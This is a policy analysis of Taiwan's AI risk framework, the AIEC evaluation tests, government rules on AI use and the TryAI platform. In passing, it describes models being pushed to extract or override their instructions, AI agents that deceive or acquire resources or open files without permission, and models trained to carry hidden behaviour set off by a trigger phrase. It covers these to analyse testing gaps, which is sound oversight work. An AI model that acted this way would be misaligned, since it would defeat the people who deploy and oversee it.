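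Suppose the county objects that caseworkers check every refusal, that applicants can appeal, and that the system has an excellent AIEC report on fairness. The objection should fail because moda tells regulators to judge the application by its own objective characteristics and to disregard how far existing laws, administrative measures or technical means reduce the risk. The caseworkers' checks and the appeals are clearly safeguards of this kind. If the county offers the AIEC report as proof that safeguards work, the report is evidence of mitigation and belongs in the fourth step. This is an interpretation of the text, since the framework does not discuss test scores.

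The county could reply that fairness is a characteristic of the model and not a safeguard added to it. If the company trained the model to treat applicants equally, that training is hard to classify as one or the other, and the text does not settle the point. The county would probably lose anyway, because the possibility of serious harm is enough. If the system wrongly labelled 1% of 20,000 applicants as ineligible, 200 people would be at risk of losing relief, and an error rate of 0.1% would still put 20 at risk.

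ADI's 2024 guideline calculates risk roughly as impact multiplied by probability, so the improvement from 1% to 0.1% would cut the risk by nine-tenths. Under the 2026 framework, the answer at the third step is "yes" at both 1% and 0.1%. A bad score could influence this step more than a good one, because it could convince an unsure regulator that serious harm is possible.

Disregarding safeguards at this stage makes sense because they can be removed later. A county could avoid the high-risk finding by promising that caseworkers would check every refusal, then cut the caseworkers a year later. The drawback is that a system with strong safeguards gets the same label as one with weak safeguards. Safeguards count in the developer's favor only at the fourth step, where better protection can mean fewer new requirements.

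At that step, the ministry rates the existing protection against each risk, and tests become much more useful. To check for discrimination, testers could submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, as in AIEC's fairness test. ADI's list of attributes includes place of residence, disability and family caregiving, all relevant to welfare. But someone who cares for a disabled parent may be entitled to more help, so a different answer could be correct. The ministry would have to decide which details should affect the answer before anyone could score the test.

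Testing for over-reliance means testing the caseworkers as well as the model. The county could put 100 deliberately wrong suggestions among the real ones and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they caught 60, their review would provide only partial protection, however well the model did on its own. AIEC's 2024 tests did not include a test like this. ADI warned in the guideline that results from a controlled setting may differ from performance in actual use.

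If the results were good enough, the ministry could rate the protection as sufficient and add no further measures for that risk. The system would still be high-risk, and the duties on warnings and liability would still apply.

### How AIEC's tests match the risk types

Four of the 20 risk types correspond closely to items that AIEC had tests for in 2024, though those tests cover only part of each risk. A fifth, lack of transparency or explainability, matches two items on ADI's list, but AIEC had no test for either.

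| Risk type | AIEC item | What the 2024 test checked | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and attacks | Security | Attempts to extract or override instructions | Corrupted training data and hardware flaws |
| Privacy and data protection | Privacy | Identity, telephone and card numbers in replies | Whether the developer collected the data lawfully |
| Unfair discrimination | Fairness | Different answers after a change of personal attribute | Unequal outcomes among real users |
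| False or misleading information | Accuracy | Use of Taiwanese vocabulary | Whether the model's statements are true |

The other 15 types have no clear counterpart in the 2024 tests, though a few overlap slightly with them. For instance, the security test checks whether users can get around a model's rules, which is one way to obtain illegal content. ADI's guideline also named departure from human norms as a risk, but ADI wrote no test for it.

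Some of these gaps are serious. Moda's examples of dangerous capabilities include deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without human direction. To test for them, AIEC would need to find out whether a model can do these things when someone tries hard to make it, which a quiz about Taiwanese society doesn't measure.

AI agents need a different test method. AIEC's 2024 tool sent a question and checked the reply, but the danger with an agent is in what it does. An agent might answer every question politely and then open files it has no permission to read. Testers would have to give the agent a simulated office with accounts, files and limits on its authority, and record everything it did.

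Regulators could not assess most of the social harms by testing a single model, so AIEC is not at fault for lacking tests for them. For example, whether AI widens inequality depends on how many employers adopt it, which workers they replace and how the government responds. Regulators would need labour statistics and economic research to assess that.

The newer sovereign-AI benchmark fits the framework's risks only slightly better than the old vocabulary test, because it catches more factual errors. Its questions on Taiwanese values don't test for the risk of cognitive warfare and loss of information sovereignty, which concerns people using AI to manipulate public debate on a large scale. A model could answer every values question correctly and still write 10,000 fake comments for anyone who asked. The tests that moda plans for law, finance, education and medicine may help catch errors in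 those fields, but moda has not presented them as tests of agents or dangerous capabilities.

### Where a regulator could use AIEC

AIEC's clearest potential role is in the framework's response measures. If the risk is serious enough, a regulator can consider review before a system goes into operation, and can require a recognised third party (經認可之第三方機構) to assess its risks and audit it. The framework does not specify who grants this recognition or what standard the third party must meet. AIEC or one of its laboratories could seek recognition, but so could a university, a hospital or a private company.

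Regulators could find other evaluators in a June 2026 register of AI service providers from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部). It has a category for organisations that test other developers' models and report on their validity, stability and general usefulness. Being listed does not make an organisation a recognised third party under the framework.

An audit also covers more than AIEC's published benchmark. For the welfare system, an auditor would need to examine the county's records, the handling of personal data and the reasons for past refusals. AIEC could test the language model while another body did the rest. Independence might be a problem in telecommunications and the other industries under moda, because AIEC would be working for the ministry that writes their rules.

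Regulators could also use AIEC less formally. They can require companies to provide explanatory documents and verifiable information, and an AIEC report might qualify. They can also help an industry write a self-regulatory code, which could recommend AIEC's tests. The framework suggests that regulators consider giving companies that adopt such codes priority in government purchasing, so taking a voluntary test could help a company win government contracts.

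The stakes would be highest if a ban were proposed under Article 16. In the framework, moda adds a condition that is not in the Article, namely that current technical means cannot effectively manage or reduce the risk. A developer could offer test results to show that its safeguards work, and a regulator could use failed tests to show that they do not. A good score might therefore keep a product on the market, even though the score could not remove the high-risk finding.

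### Sector rules and the health ministry's centres

It is unclear whether any sector rule issued since July 2026 cites AIEC. Much of the rule-making is still to come. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) includes reviewing and adapting the rules for key fields of AI in its 2027 plan, and the Act's deadline is January 2028.

The closest known link between AIEC and the regulators is ADI's plan for other ministries to help with future tests. The plan would not require banks or schools to take those tests, or regulators to act on the scores.

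A regulator can also build its own evaluators, as the Ministry of Health and Welfare has done. The ministry's *Welcome to Taiwan's Three National AI Centers* describes three kinds of centre in a network of 16 hospitals. The page calls the AI Basic Act a draft, so the centres predate the risk framework.

The ministry and the Taiwan Food and Drug Administration selected five medical centres for external validation, which tests a model on patient data not used to build it. Many medical models learn from only a few hundred or a few thousand cases and become noticeably less accurate in other hospitals. The validation centres give developers larger datasets that better reflect Taiwan's population. A model that reads chest scans, for example, could do well at the hospital that trained it and poorly on scans from another hospital's older machines. AIEC's questions on language and values would not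 reveal this problem.

A second kind of centre runs randomised controlled trials in several hospitals, comparing patients whose doctors use an AI tool with those whose doctors do not. The ministry wants the results to inform decisions on whether National Health Insurance should pay for the tool. The third kind develops rules for using AI responsibly in hospitals, including rules on privacy, fairness and accountability.

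These evaluations are much more clearly tied to practical decisions than AIEC's rankings are. The Ministry of Health and Welfare designed the validation centres to help developers get regulatory approval, and the trials to help decide payment. It does not claim that either is compulsory, but a company with a diagnostic tool has an obvious reason to go to these centres first. It might still use AIEC to check whether a medical chatbot understands Taiwanese patients or reveals their identity numbers.

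The same ministry's hospital centres would be less useful in the welfare case, because patient data and clinical trials cannot show whether a county wrongly refuses relief. The ministry would need past applications, experts in welfare law and tests with caseworkers. AIEC could contribute its privacy, security and fairness tests if it ran them on the county's complete system, not just the language model inside it.

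## AI use inside government and the models AIEC checks

Government agencies both regulate AI and use it. Taipei's tax office has a chatbot for tax questions, and the courts use speech recognition to produce transcripts. AIEC has a more definite role in government use of AI than in sector regulation, because moda says the centre evaluates every language model on TryAI, the platform where central agencies try out models. An agency that wants to use one of those models must also consider the cabinet's 2023 guidelines on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and Article 19 of the AI Basic Act.

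### The 2023 guidelines

The NSTC presented the guidelines to the cabinet on 31 August 2023. Most likely, the cabinet approved a draft in August and the NSTC issued the final version in October. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the cabinet had passed the guidelines and that they would take effect the next day, but the Executive Yuan's announcement calls the text a draft, and moda's later list of AI rules dates the NSTC's release to October.

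Under the guidelines, the official handling a matter must make the final judgement on anything the AI produces. The AI may not replace the official's own thinking, creativity or dealings with other people, and an agency may not base a decision solely on output that nobody has checked. Officials must write confidential documents themselves, without generative AI. An agency that uses generative AI to help with its work or services should disclose this appropriately, and it must ask its contractors to follow the guidelines.

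Officials also may not give a generative AI system confidential or personal information, or anything their agency has not agreed to release. The exception is a closed model that runs on the agency's own premises. Once the agency has confirmed that the system is secure, staff may use it according to how confidential the material is. This exception is in the rule on entering information but not in the rule on writing documents, so on a strict reading, an official could use a local model to search a confidential file but not to draft one.

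The *Public Sector AI Playbook*, a Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) handbook dated 28 January 2026, classes the guidelines as administrative guidance (行政指導), the same category as ADI's 2024 evaluation guideline. The guidelines carry no penalties of their own, but an official who pasted a confidential file into a public chatbot could still break secrecy or personal data laws.

The guidelines came out about two months before AIEC opened and do not mention it. The playbook still cites the October 2023 version, which appears not to have been revised since.

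### What Article 19 adds

When the government uses AI to carry out its work or provide a service, Article 19 requires it to assess the risks and plan measures against them. The government must also write usage rules or set up internal controls suited to the work.

| Subject | 2023 guidelines | Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Executive Yuan and its agencies | "Government" |
| Technology | Generative AI | All AI |
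| Risk | Officials judge the risks of each output | Government must assess risks and plan a response |
| Usage rules or internal controls | Agencies may adopt them | Government must adopt one or the other |
| Final judgement by a person | Required | Not mentioned |
| Confidential documents | No generative AI in drafting | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of use | Appropriate disclosure | Not mentioned |

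Article 19 covers more systems than the 2023 guidelines. The playbook describes an interior ministry system that uses more than 150 million records to find the 1% of older people most in need of help. Article 19 covers this system, but the guidelines normally would not, because it predicts need and does not generate text. The courts' transcription system belongs to the Judicial Yuan, a separate branch of government from the Executive Yuan. The guidelines only invite other branches to follow them, while "government" in Article 19 almost certainly includes the courts.

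The guidelines' most specific rules have not become law. Article 4 of the Act lists human oversight and the disclosure or labelling of AI output only as general principles. The ban on using generative AI to draft confidential documents remains guidance. An agency could make the 2023 rules firmer by copying them into the usage rules that Article 19 now requires.

Article 19 does not specify how the agency should assess risk, who should review the assessment or whether the agency must publish it. It also does not mention testing. An agency could therefore comply without consulting AIEC. An AIEC report alone would not be enough, because the agency has to assess its own use of the model.

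### Guidance since the Act

No government-wide rule for carrying out Article 19 appears to have come out in 2026. The playbook is the nearest substitute. moda tested a draft for a year and issued the final version two weeks after the Act took effect. The playbook's risk checklist cites the 2023 guidelines and the Cyber Security Management Act, but not Article 19.

Even so, an agency that worked through the checklist properly would do much of what Article 19 requires. It would record the model's purpose and method, test the model before building the system, keep a record of each version, and give users a way to report bias. The weakness is that the agency itself marks each item as "done", "not done" or "not applicable". The playbook suggests outside review but does not require it, and moda concedes that no clear standard for auditing AI exists yet.

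Some public bodies already had rules of the kind Article 19 calls for. Taipei City's guidelines of 9 September 2024, for example, include a standard procedure and a checklist for city staff. Moda and the government's personnel agency released a trial version of guidance on the AI skills civil servants need on 9 June 2026, according to the Central News Agency. Training may help staff write better risk assessments, but the skills guidance does not replace those assessments.

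AIEC could help with the assessments, though ministries are free to decline. In an April 2026 report to parliament, moda said that, in response to the Act, the centre could give ministries advice, technical support and testing as they set up their own ways of evaluating AI. It also planned to work with ministries on tools for particular concerns, such as children, gender equality and human rights. The report's wording about providing or recommending tools closely follows Article 5 without citing it.

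### Buying AI

No published purchasing rule appears to require an AIEC test. The playbook advises agencies to decide whether to accept a finished system based on a combination of model performance, system stability, user experience and fairness between groups. For instance, a question-answering service might have to reply within five seconds on average and satisfy at least 80% of users.

As an example of unfairness, moda describes software that screens job applications. The software is unfair by this measure if it correctly passes 90% of suitable men but only 70% of suitable women. AIEC's 2024 fairness test could reveal the same kind of bias but would not produce these figures. To calculate them, the agency would need real applications and a reliable judgement of who was suitable.

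The playbook then refers agencies to AIEC for information and practice questions. These could help an agency write its contract, but the agency still chooses the tests and the pass mark.

A separate registration scheme gives companies a more concrete advantage. By April 2026, moda had registered 251 AI services from 163 companies. The ministry recommends these companies for the government's joint supply contracts (共同供應契約), which let agencies order from suppliers on terms already agreed. The ministry's description of the scheme does not mention AIEC.

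### TryAI

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) set up TryAI because agencies were hesitant to adopt AI, found it expensive and had few uses for it. The ministry's *MODA Launches Government AI Application Sandbox* calls the approach "try-before-you-buy", meaning an agency can find out what it needs before it signs a contract.

According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government AI Trial Platform (TryAI)*, the platform offers more than 32 language models. They include commercial ones such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and open or Taiwanese ones such as Llama, Gemma and TAIDE. It also has over 20 ready-made assistants for tasks such as summarising minutes and drafting official documents.

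TryAI is open to the five branches of government and to ministries and other bodies directly under the Executive Yuan. County and city governments are not included, so the county in the welfare example could not open its own accounts. Each agency gets 100 accounts and a limited allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure use. It can buy more through a joint supply contract or earn more by sharing a successful project or an assistant it has built.

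An agency can upload its own documents to build a specialised assistant, then connect it to the agency's internal systems for testing. If the trial goes well, the agency can package the service with Docker, a tool that bundles software with everything it needs to run, and move it to its own servers or a cloud service. The Ministry of Digital Affairs describes this process but doesn't mention an approval step. The agency must still assess the risks under Article 19.

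All models on TryAI undergo AIEC evaluation, which the ministry lists under "Model Security Reviews". The ministry gives no pass mark, so a model with a mediocre result could be on the platform. It also does not specify which tests AIEC uses. The heading suggests the privacy and security tests, but if AIEC runs only its sovereign-AI benchmark, the evaluation provides little information about security.

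It is also unclear whether AIEC tests updated versions of models. TryAI adds new models on a rolling basis, and companies often change a commercial model while keeping its name. In 2024, Tang promised pilot developers reports on updates, but that promise predates TryAI and may not extend to it.

AIEC added 25 models to its benchmark in the five weeks before September 2026. At that pace, each round of retesting for 32 models would take more than six weeks, although AIEC may be able to work faster. An agency should therefore check the date and version of any AIEC result before relying on it.

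### The bar on Chinese models

TryAI excludes models from the People's Republic of China, however well they score. This is consistent with a broader law, the amended Cyber Security Management Act. Since 1 December 2025, Article 11 of the act has barred government agencies from downloading, installing or using products that endanger national cybersecurity. Moda says these include information and communications products from mainland Chinese, Hong Kong and Macau brands. The ban also covers devices that agencies issue to staff for work.

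A ban by origin deals with risks that AIEC's question-and-answer tests could miss. If an agency uses a model over the internet, testing its answers does not show who can read the agency's questions. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and testers would have to guess the phrase to discover the hidden behavior. The risk of outsiders reading the questions is much smaller if the model runs on the agency's own servers without an internet connection, but the risk of hidden behavior remains.

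Models with mixed origins are difficult to classify. Developers often train an open model further, so a Taiwanese company could sell a model that it built on a Chinese one. TryAI bars models "originating from" China, which could cover such a product, but moda has not explained how it decides which models count. An agency would have to ask the supplier which model it started from, since a test score would not show this.

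### Choosing a model to draft replies to the public

Suppose the Ministry of Labor wants AI to draft replies to emails about unemployment benefits. Officials will check each draft before sending it. The ministry's goal, taken from an example in the playbook, is to shorten the public's wait for a reply by two days.

AIEC's results can help the ministry shortlist models for language and local knowledge, and for privacy and security if AIEC has run those tests too. The results don't show whether a model knows the current benefit rules. The ministry could upload the rules so that the assistant looks up the relevant passage before it answers, but that would be a different system from the one AIEC tested. Even the top-ranked model could give wrong advice if an uploaded document is outdated.

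The emails may limit the choice of model further. They contain names, identity numbers and details of people's jobs, which officials may not enter into a generative AI system unless it is closed and local. TryAI encrypts data and keeps each agency's files separate, but a commercial model on a company's servers is still not local. The ministry could remove the personal details first, or use an open model on its own servers. The top three models in AIEC's September ranking were all commercial, so a ministry that needed a local model would probably have to choose a lower-ranked one.

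The ministry then needs to test the models on the actual task. It could take 200 old emails, remove the personal details and have experienced staff mark each model's draft replies. Suppose a commercial model makes 16 mistakes, two of which give the wrong deadline or amount, and an open model makes 10, including six of that kind. A wrong deadline could make someone lose a benefit, so the ministry might reasonably prefer the commercial model despite its higher total. It should try more emails before deciding, because the difference between two and six could easily be due to chance. Staff make mistakes too, so the ministry should also mark replies they wrote, for comparison.

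The ministry also needs to plan for human review. The playbook advises officials to form their own view before consulting the AI and not to let it send letters on its own. The ministry could let the system save drafts but not send them. It must also give officials enough time to check each draft, which may use up some of the two days it hoped to save. It also has to decide what disclosure is appropriate when an official has rewritten half of a draft.

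These decisions would form most of the risk assessment under Article 19, with the AIEC result as one piece of evidence. The ministry should keep the 200 emails and the marked answers. If the supplier later changes the model, staff can run the same emails again and check whether it gets more deadlines wrong.
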